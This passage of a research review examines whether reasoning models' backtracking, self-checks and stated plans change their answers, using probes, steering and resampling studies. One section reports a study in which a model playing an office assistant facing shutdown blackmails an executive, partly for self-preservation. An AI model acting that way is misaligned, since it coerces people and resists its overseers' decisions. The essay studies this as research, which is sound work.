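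The detector was also narrow, since it missed any revision made without a cue, read only the first 4,096 characters of a trace, and relied on a judge whose instructions described shifts as rare. These limits matter most for the larger models the team tested as a check. The paper gives the share of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces with a shift as at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in two others. It also reports R1's accuracy as about 54% without a shift and 20% with one. A much smaller model distilled from R1 scored 94.3% on the same problems in DeepSeek's evaluation, so something in the paper's set-up, perhaps a length limit or strict answer matching, probably lowered R1's accuracy.

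### The signal before "Wait"

An experimenter can avoid the problem of unequal beginnings by making a model backtrack more or less often and measuring how its answers change. This requires finding what triggers the backtracking.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction in activation space linked to backtracking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They averaged the model's activations at positions shortly before it backtracked and subtracted the average over all positions. When they added a multiple of the resulting direction to the activations while the model was writing, a method called steering, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

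The direction worked best when taken from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. So the conditions for backtracking start building several tokens before the model writes "Wait". The direction seems to represent something more abstract that later layers turn into backtracking, since it didn't simply make the word "wait" more likely as the next token.

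The team also ran the original base model on the same traces and computed a direction from its activations. The two directions were similar (cosine similarity about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The base model's direction triggered backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently already represented whatever precedes backtracking, and fine-tuning trained it to backtrack in response.

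This is good evidence of a shared ingredient, but it comes from only one model, which learned by imitating R1's traces rather than by reinforcement learning. The direction was also present through much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, so it can't trigger backtracking by itself. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less than the direction did. Ward and colleagues didn't test whether the extra backtracking improved answers.

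*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* (2026) reports that models backtrack in 3% to 10% of the chunks of a trace, and that one backtrack makes another nearby more likely. Probes on the model's activations predicted backtracking in the next chunk better than features of the text did. At best, the probes caught 47% of cases, with false alarms on 5% of the other chunks. If 5% of chunks backtrack, only about a third of the alarms would be correct. Much of what determines whether a model backtracks is therefore either hard to read from its activations or not settled until just before it happens.

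*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) reports in its abstract that removing the internal signal that drives backtracking cut the rate of backtracking roughly in half without changing how often models were right. This held in several model families, in mathematics and in other kinds of reasoning. In one model, the researchers traced the mechanism in more detail and found four parts. Three were already in the base model: a sensor, an evaluator that tracks whether the current line of reasoning is correct, and the part that finally produces the backtracking word. Reinforcement learning added the fourth, a gate that combines the sensor and the evaluator.

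If an evaluator of correctness feeds into the decision, the model backtracks partly because its network has detected that its reasoning is going wrong. One would expect this of a search, but not of a habit of writing "Wait" at regular intervals. The result does challenge the assumption that backtracking then leads to better answers.

This result challenges the usefulness of only the backtracking that disappeared. The half that remained may have been the useful half, if the strongest cases depend on more than the one signal. The lost half may also have included as many helpful turns as harmful ones, just as some of the Qwen model's second passes corrected answers and others made them wrong. Or the models may have kept correcting themselves without any explicit sign of it in the text, as the small Qwen model did on Countdown.

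A small loss in accuracy would also be hard to detect. If backtracking added 4 points in total and every instance contributed equally, halving it would lower accuracy by 2 points. On a test of 500 problems with 80% accuracy, chance alone typically shifts a score by about 1.8 points. Backtracks that models could lose without becoming less accurate can reasonably be called "decorative", but to show that backtracking in general is decorative, the experiment would have to suppress nearly all of it without lowering accuracy.

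### Confident and uncertain traces

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models backtrack as often when they have already settled on an answer as when they are unsure, which would be expected if backtracking were only a matter of style. It studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option multiple-choice questions and used three methods to estimate the model's eventual answer at each point in a trace.

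Boppana and colleagues first trained a probe to predict the probability of each option from the activations at all the tokens so far, learning which tokens to weight most. Ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than guessing. The team also cut traces short and made the model answer at once. Finally, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer, if any, the first model had committed to. When the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the model is writing as if it were undecided after it has in effect decided. The team calls such text performative.

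They found much of it on MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall. The probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy only later. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it favored one option with over 90% confidence before it had written anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but its confidence did not change.

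On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For R1, the rates at which the probe and the reader gained accuracy over a trace differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. On GPQA, the harder test, the reader therefore gained accuracy from the text at almost the same rate as the probe did from the model's internal state. The contrast between tests was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

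Early commitment also means much of the text on easy questions is unnecessary for the answer. When the team stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens, and the probe's answers kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy.

To study changes of course, the team separated out the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. The reading model then labeled each paragraph-length step in which R1 backtracked, expressed a sudden realization or reconsidered something.

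| Per step | Confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

R1 changed course more than twice as often when it was less confident, which is evidence against pure habit. But the abstract's statement that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts of belief is much too strong. At these rates, a confident trace of 50 steps would contain one change of course on average, and a less confident trace of the same length would contain 2.25. Most of these changes were reconsiderations, and outright backtracking was so rare that its figures come from few cases. The less confident traces also came from harder questions, and a model could have learned to express doubt whenever a question looks hard.

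The link would be stronger if the text changed course at about the time the model's internal answer changed, and sometimes it did. On a question about Python, R1 first favored the answer that fits the older version of the language. At step 38 it wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe's reading at about the same point.

Across many traces, the team found no consistent pattern. They counted a change of at least 20 points in the leading option's probability as a shift and looked at the ten steps around it. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this didn't hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, changes of course tended to come before the shifts. Different windows and thresholds gave substantially different results. The evidence therefore links backtracking to uncertainty about a question as a whole, not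 to particular changes of mind. The probe could easily miss some of those changes because it tracks only the choice among four options, and a model may favor option B throughout while it drops a bad derivation and tries another.

### Late bursts and lost answers

The timing of backtracking may matter more than its frequency. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports on 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems. A single early repair was often compatible with a correct answer. Wrong traces more often contained moderate to severe backtracks that persisted and clustered late than correct ones did. A rule that stopped traces when such clusters appeared worked better than stopping them at a fixed length, at least in the early and middle parts of a trace.

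This is useful for deciding when to give up on an attempt. But late backtracking, like frequent switching, may result from failure rather than cause it, since a model stops once it finds a convincing answer.

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the ideas that models reach when they reconsider. It tested 11 recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures, characters and their arrangement stand for a word or phrase. Language models then split each reasoning trace into states and scored each state on whether the favored answer was right, how much of the necessary evidence the tested model had used, and whether the evidence fitted the answer.

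All 11 models were more accurate in their final answers than in their initial ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Qwen 3.8 Max was right 50.0% of the time with its initial answer and 58.4% with its final one. It corrected 22.8% of its wrong answers and changed 5.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. Both answers come from the same attempt, so these comparisons avoid the unequal starting points that distort comparisons between traces. However, they don't separate the effect of backtracking from that of everything else the model did between the two answers.

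Models also failed to keep between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better states they reached. The highest rate was Doubao 2.1 Pro's, which lost 653 of 1,084. In 33% to 67% of traces where a model detected a conflict between its answer and the evidence, it made no effective revision afterward.

Some of these losses are to be expected, because the scoring used the correct answer and the models had to choose without it. A solver who considers the right phrase but does not choose it has judged badly, but may still have compared the options. The figures are also less informative for models that show little of their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible traces averaged 105 characters, compared with about 19,200 for Kimi K3.

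An experiment with two of the models suggests that one reason revision fails is that a model's earlier reasoning can keep it on a wrong answer even after it has identified a conflict. The team took traces that identified a conflict but still favored a wrong answer, then had the model continue with either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a neutral summary of the evidence and the conflict. Removing the earlier reasoning reduced how often Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer from 57% to 25%, and how often Qwen 3.8 Max did so from 48% to 9%.

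However, backtracking improves an answer only if the model finds a better one and recognizes it. The models seldom found the right answer after abandoning a wrong one. Removing the history raised repairs only from 10% to 18% for the first model and from 11% to 16% for the second, and it also led the models to abandon some correct answers. With three fresh attempts per puzzle, Qwen 3.7 Plus found the right answer to 16 of 60 puzzles but chose it for only 10.

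The same difficulty appears when models can actually undo a step instead of only writing that they are backtracking. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models draw paths through grid puzzles one step at a time, following rules about what each path must pass, separate or enclose. When the models could undo steps, all eight reached the end of the grid more often. Three of the weaker models also solved more puzzles, by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model, reached the end in 94% of puzzles instead of 85%, but its share of solved puzzles fell by 5.8 percentage points.

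Undoing a step lets a model escape a dead end, which is easy to recognize when the model reaches it. Undoing a step helps with a broken rule only if the model notices the problem before the attempt ends. GPT-OSS's drop in performance may have little to do with backtracking itself, since the model rarely used the option. Offering the extra move may have disrupted its play.

### Changing an answer without words

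In all these cases except the undo move, backtracking appears in text, so it is hard to tell whether the model changed its answer or only wrote as if it had. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can change its answer without writing anything. It passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give.

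Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, and recorded its answer after each of 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes, then a different option led for at least three and became the final answer. When asked how to classify starfish, the model first settled on "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

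The model reversed its choice in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. In 72% of reversals it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% it ended on the right answer. The model also took 54% more passes to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

The benefit may be smaller than it looks. The model abandoned the closest wrong option in 72% of reversals, the next closest in 22% and the least close in 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so either the model never abandoned a right answer or the count excludes those cases. If the model always starts from a wrong option, switching at random among the other three would reach the right one 33% of the time, so the 52% should be compared with that figure.

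It is also debatable whether this is search. The early passes may give a rough answer, based on which words go together, that later passes refine. In a search, the model would evaluate "fish" and replace it because it scored poorly. The readings show the order in which the options led but not why one replaced another. An experimenter could test this by altering the activations so that "fish" scored well and checking whether the model still replaced it.

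The reversals show that a model can abandon a plausible wrong answer without writing "Wait", and apparently without being rewarded for it. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn to predict the next token on about 800 billion tokens of text, heavy in code and mathematics and with some instruction data, and they describe no reinforcement learning. An ordinary transformer lacks Huginn's loop, so it may have to write to reconsider for as long as Huginn does.

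## Whether self-verification changes the answer

A model that reconsiders its answer in writing needs a way to tell whether that answer is right, and a check can provide one. In the Countdown trace, line 7 ends with "Check: 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target." A line like this improves answers only if the model can produce the check, judge the result correctly, and act on that judgment by keeping a right answer or looking for a better one.

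A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It may write "let me verify" and then copy its earlier result, or notice an error and submit the answer anyway. It may also judge an answer correctly internally without writing that judgment down.

Failures at each stage of self-verification compound, so the total gain in accuracy can be small. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time. It checks 90% of its answers, notices 60% of the errors in those it checks, gives up the answer in 70% of those cases and then finds the right one 30% of the time. It therefore corrects 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 11% of its wrong answers, which raises accuracy by 2.3 percentage points if it never abandons a right answer.

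### Checking a finished answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five mathematics benchmarks and had a language model mark every line that gave a possible final answer. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. The team counted everything after the first marked line as reflection.

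More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because reflection can't correct an answer that is already right. In the team's experiment with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% when a small detector stopped the model at its first answer. Without the detector, reflection had therefore corrected, on balance, about a fifth of the wrong first answers (3.8 of 19.1 points), and more than half on MATH-500 (3.0 of 5.6 points). Some of the loss may come from the detector stopping the model too soon, because it could mistake an intermediate result for an answer.

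The team also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, but it increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This is good evidence that training did little to improve reflection after the first answer. It is weaker evidence about self-verification in general, because a model can also check intermediate results before its first answer, and improvements in those checks would show up as higher first-answer accuracy.

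Imitation didn't teach models to correct themselves either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on traces that corrected a wrong answer, traces that only confirmed a right one, and mixtures of the two. Whatever the mixture, the models corrected a wrong answer on the next try only about 4% to 6% of the time. One possible explanation is that models can learn from written corrections how to fix an error but not how to detect one.

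### Correctness in the activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that a model's activations often contain information about whether its answer is right. A model might therefore confirm nearly every answer even when its activations distinguish right ones from wrong ones. They studied QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They cut each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", labeled the answer in each piece as right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of the piece.

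They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was over 0.9 on AIME, although that test covered only 25 problems. The probes didn't always transfer to other subjects. One trained on school mathematics scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

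The probes may partly detect how difficult the problem is, since right answers are more common on easy problems. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would separate difficulty from correctness.

The team then stopped the Llama model whenever the probe's confidence in an answer reached 90%. On MATH, the model used 19% fewer tokens and still got 88.6% of the problems right. With a threshold of 85%, it used about 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to five points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

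The model had therefore kept checking after its activations indicated that the answer was probably right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. That fairly describes when the model stops, but the model may still use the information to choose which answer to submit. The Llama model learned by imitating R1's traces, so it may have copied how often R1 rechecks.

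Zhang and colleagues also report that the activations predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written it. For the Llama model on MATH, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79% accurate at the end. But about 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so a probe that always predicted success would have been about as accurate as this one was at the end.

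### The True Thinking Score

A probe can show that a model has information about its answer, but not whether a written check affects that answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures such effects with a True Thinking Score for each sentence of a trace. Zhao, Sun and colleagues later extended the work to models from 2026.

They compare four versions of the trace up to that sentence. The sentence is either intact or altered, and so is everything before it. To alter text, they add a small random amount, between −3 and 3, to its numbers. If the sentence being scored has no numbers, they delete it. They then append "The final result is" and record the probability that the model gives to its original final answer:

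necessity = P(answer), sentence intact − P(answer), sentence altered, with the earlier text intact

sufficiency = P(answer), sentence intact − P(answer), sentence altered, with the earlier text altered

True Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) ÷ 2

The probabilities in this example are invented. When lines 1 to 6 are intact, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.98 with the check at the end of line 7 intact and 0.97 with it altered, so the check's necessity is 0.01. When lines 1 to 6 contain wrong numbers, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.20, so its sufficiency is 0.30. The score is the average of the two, 0.155. Altering only the check would have shown almost no effect, because the earlier lines already supported the answer.

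Some real checks have practically no effect on a model's confidence, whether the earlier text is intact or altered. Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result by repeating the derivation. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by 6.4 × 10⁻¹² with the earlier text intact and by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with it altered, for a score of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹².

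Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has minimal effect on the model's answer, and mostly use a cutoff of 0.005, or an average change of half a percentage point. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were at or below this cutoff, as were more than 30% of those by Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, every sentence of a recheck scored below 0.005. The model had found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same number to more decimal places.

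A redundant step can score low even if the model used it, and this is especially likely on MATH, which is easy for these models. The percentages therefore don't mean that 30% or 60% of what the models wrote went unused.

The score also measures only the immediate effect of a step. Line 5 of the Countdown trace sets the subgoal of making 8, which helps the model two lines later. If the model had to answer right after line 5, it might fail with or without the subgoal, so the subgoal would score low. This could help explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher.

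Removing many steps at once partly protects against the problem of redundancy. Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from the traces of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model and had it answer from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring half preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for the final answer once the rest existed. The model may still have needed some of it to write the rest, since the remaining steps could include results it had reached using the deleted ones.

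The team also trained Nemotron3-Nano on 300 of its own traces after cutting the lowest-scoring half of the steps. The paper says this shortened the model's reasoning on MATH by 66%, but its table shows a drop from 732 tokens to 488, which is a third. The new length is about 67% of the old one, which may explain the mistake. Accuracy stayed at 88%.

### When a model ignores a correct check

If a check contradicts the rest of the trace and still has no effect, redundancy can't be the reason. To find such cases, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier text but left a correct, low-scoring check unchanged. They then selected the cases where the model followed the altered text and gave a wrong answer.

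To make the model use the check, they steered it at every token of the check, along the direction from steps that scored zero to steps that scored very high. At the most effective layer, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers.

The same method could make models follow mistakes. When the team added the direction at altered steps that a Qwen model distilled from R1 had been ignoring, the model changed its right answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. The effect was weaker for a Llama model, at 18% compared with 4%. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, but the comparison with random directions is good evidence that something in the activations affects how much a model relies on a step.

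The 51% is harder to interpret. In a related test, where the team tried to make models disregard a misleading step, random directions turned between 21% and 77% of wrong answers into right ones, so some of the recovery could come simply from disturbing the model. Siding with a long derivation over one line that disagrees with it is also not obviously a failure of judgment.

Earlier text can influence a judgment even when it should be irrelevant. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, trained small transformers on records of a program solving 3-SAT puzzles, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Whether to backtrack depends only on the current settings, not on the order in which the solver tried them. But when the team presented the same position after two different histories,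 an ordinary transformer chose the same next action only 71% of the time.

Preventing the network from looking back at earlier steps necessarily raised this to 100%, and it also increased the share of puzzles solved. The team suggests that clearing earlier text from the context might help language models in the same way. The rebus experiment, in which two models kept wrong answers less often without their earlier reasoning, gives this some support.

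### Rewarding good judgment

Ordinary RLVR rewards a check only if it leads to a correct final answer. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports how this affects judgment in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained a separate copy on each of five kinds of task and another copy on all five together. Each copy then judged its own solutions, once from the final answer alone and once from the whole trace. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks.

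| Reinforcement learning on | Judging from the answer | Judging from the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Programming | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Using tools | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Judging from the answer improved in every case, but judging from the whole trace usually got worse. Across the models in *To Mix or To Merge*, better solvers tended to be better at judging answers (correlation 0.63) and worse at judging traces (−0.53). With at most nine models, correlations of this size could be due to chance. The models also judged different solutions, and a better solver's errors may be harder to spot.

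The fall to 58.1 is too large to dismiss. The biggest drop was on tasks with exact instructions, from 72.3 to 27.5. A trace may contain a plan to write exactly three bullet points while the output has four, and a judge that reads the plan may approve the answer. Scores also fell by about 20 points on programming, where this explanation fits less well. Training with tools may have helped because the model had to respond to the result of each action, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

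Developers can also reward a model for judging answers correctly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own answers were right. The judging examples contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model couldn't succeed by approving everything. The table compares the models on solving problems, averaged over six benchmarks, and on judging another model's solutions.

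| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judgment. The claim about judgment holds for the two smaller models. In the largest, training to solve improved judgment by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge.

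More surprisingly, the models trained to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and used far fewer tokens (1,152 instead of 4,458 for the largest model). One likely reason is that the judges practiced solving too, since an obvious way to judge a proposed answer is to work out the question and compare. Training to solve may also have been easy to match because it added little. The smallest model's majority-vote score on MATH-500 was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. All three models belong to a family in which even random rewards can raise scores, so the experiment needs a control with random verdicts.

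Traces with planted errors give better evidence that the judges learned to act on their judgments. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the openings of traces for 1,545 problems to include mistakes, then had the models continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than the others, while training to solve barely helped.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best for the 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 40.3%. Combining both in every training step lowered its score to 37.2%. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a 560-billion-parameter model. The developers had the model judge its own attempts whenever its progress stalled. They report that it learned faster but give no figures.

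### The cost of rejecting a right answer

Phua and colleagues show that when a search never returns to a rejected branch, wrongly rejecting good branches during a check does far more damage than wrongly accepting bad ones.

Suppose a path to a solution has M branch points, and at each one the checker wrongly rejects the path with probability α. The path survives only if the checker accepts it every time, so

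P(path survives) = (1 − α)^M

With M = 20, the path survives 82% of the time if α is 0.01 but only 36% of the time if α is 0.05. So a checker that approves 95% of good branches can lose most solutions that are 20 decisions deep.

This is a lower bound on success, because a puzzle may have several solutions. The team tested it on 3-SAT puzzles with 50 variables by adding random errors to a perfect checker.

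| Good branches wrongly rejected | Chance that one path survives (M = 20) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 100% |
| 5% | 36% | 96% |
| 10% | 12% | 89% |
| 20% | 1% | 56% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 17% |

Accepting bad branches was much less harmful than wrongly rejecting good ones, which can remove the solution. Even when the checker missed half of the dead ends, the program solved every puzzle, although it took longer, because it eventually ran into a contradiction and backed up.

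A language model can return to an idea it has rejected, so a wrong rejection in a trace is less final. It is still harmful when most first answers are right. Suppose 90 of 100 first answers are right, and a model's checks reject 5% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The model then rejects 4.5 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If it replaces a third of the rejected wrong answers with right ones, it gains about 1.7 right answers and risks losing 4.5.

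Such a model would do better to keep its first answer unless the evidence against it was strong, and a reward for correct final answers would favor that caution. Corrections may therefore be rare in Kang and colleagues' traces partly because keeping the first answer is a sensible response to unreliable checks.

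## What stated subgoals and plans do

Unlike a check on an earlier result, a subgoal sets up work that the model hasn't done yet, so its effect may appear only several lines later.

A stated subgoal is functional if it meets three conditions. First, the steps after it work toward it, as line 6 of the Countdown trace works toward making 8. Second, the model notices when it has reached the subgoal and moves on, or gives it up if it proves impossible. Third, the later work would change if the subgoal were different. The third condition is the most informative, because a model that was going to compute 30 − 25 + 3 anyway could write a fitting subgoal first without being guided by it.

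### Resampling a trace from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence changes where a trace ends up. They cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence in that place each time and carrying on to an answer. They compared these answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. Many of the new sentences only reworded the old one, so the team used another network to score similarity of meaning and kept the less similar ones. The measure is

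importance = sum over answers of p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is an answer's share when a different sentence replaces the original, and q is its share when the original stays. This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares are the same.

Suppose a model solves the Countdown puzzle in 90% of continuations that keep line 4 ("32 is 8 × 4") and 40% of those that replace it. If all failures count as one answer, the line's importance is 0.4 × log(0.4 ÷ 0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 0.75. If the success rates were 90% and 88%, the importance would be 0.002.

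The team studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and analyzed one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its function. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty (a category that included backtracking) were more important than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. A smaller Llama model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern.

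When Bogdan and colleagues instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. One trace shows why the methods differ. The model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it turned to converting the number to decimal, which eventually gave 419,430 and the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13, but immediate answers did not, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

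Resampling shows which sentences decide a trace's course, which are not necessarily the ones the solution needs. A calculation that the model redoes a sentence later will score low even though the solution depends on it. Plans could score higher because the model more often replaced them with something quite different. The sample is also small, and the team chose problems whose outcome was uncertain, where an early decision is most likely to matter.

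The same method can show whether later work follows a plan. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, the model wrote a sentence planning to count the 4s in the units place. Keeping that sentence made a later one, "Starting with the 4's", 39 percentage points more likely.

### Attention to plans

A transformer's attention heads determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Bogdan and colleagues found that some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks got the most attention from these heads, and calculations got little. Sentences that got more of this attention tended to have more effect on later sentences, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Checks got a lot of attention but had little importance for the answer, so attention alone doesn't show that a sentence guides the reasoning.

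Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut accuracy from 64% to 28% when they were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the difference was only four percentage points. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more useful than others, but this doesn't show that they are useful because they attend to plans.

Much of this pattern may also predate training on reasoning traces. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, ran a small Llama model on mathematics traces from a Qwen model distilled from R1. Before any training on such traces, the Llama model's receiver heads ranked the sentences much as the Qwen model's did, with a correlation of 0.70. Fine-tuning on the traces raised the correlation only to 0.78.

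### Why edits and resampling can disagree

Editing a trace by hand can give very different results from resampling it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared the two methods in a scenario where a model plays an office assistant facing shutdown and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. They started from traces that led to blackmail and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces barely changed how often the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

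Handwritten sentences changed the plan in the text right after them 65% of the time, almost as often as resampled ones (67%), so the models didn't simply ignore the edits. They seem to have returned to their original plan later. Some of the difference may also come from content, because a resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan more often than resampled ones (65% compared with 55%), so edits don't always understate a sentence's influence.

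Removing an idea is also difficult because the model may state it again later, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. Ordinary resampling had made all types of sentence look about equally important, but this stricter method showed a larger effect for plans, such as a proposal to threaten the executive by email. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were easy to remove and made almost no difference to the decision. A stated plan can thus guide what a model does even when the stated goal behind it has little effect. The model could still have been acting to preserve itself without saying so, since the prompt described the shutdown even when those statements were removed.

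Resampling and editing also test different things. Resampling compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written. In the Countdown trace, it might replace "32 is 8 × 4" with "32 is 28 + 4" and show whether the model then tries to make 28. Testing whether the model would follow an instruction to make 9 requires an edit, because the model would almost never write that instruction itself.

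### Subgoals that models repeat or drop

A model that uses its subgoals should keep track of them. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether Qwen3-8B does this in its traces on logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems. They used a language model to translate each step into a standard form, and a program to record what Qwen had established and what it could still achieve. Qwen sometimes restated a subgoal after working on others, without having made progress on it, and sometimes dropped an achievable subgoal and never completed it.

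Repeating or dropping a subgoal was only weakly associated with a wrong answer, so the model could evidently often succeed another way. Among traces of the same length on the same task, the odds of a wrong answer were 1.28 times as high when the trace repeated a subgoal and 1.24 times as high when it dropped one. They were about 10 times as high when the answer contradicted the model's own results or the task.

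Dropping a subgoal appears to use more tokens. In the median case, Li and colleagues attribute 46.7% of the trace to work outside the dropped subgoal. But this count includes useful work on other approaches, and it can run to the end of the trace because the model never completes the subgoal.

### Strategic phrases during training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that models first learn to carry out procedures reliably and then improve by exploring strategies. To separate the two, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They treat the phrases in these groups, such as "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that", as strategic and everything else as execution.

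Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. The variety of strategic phrases then rose along with accuracy and length, though in Llama this variety fell before it rose. Stronger models sometimes skipped most of the first phase. The results fit the proposed order, but greater certainty doesn't show that the procedures had become more correct.

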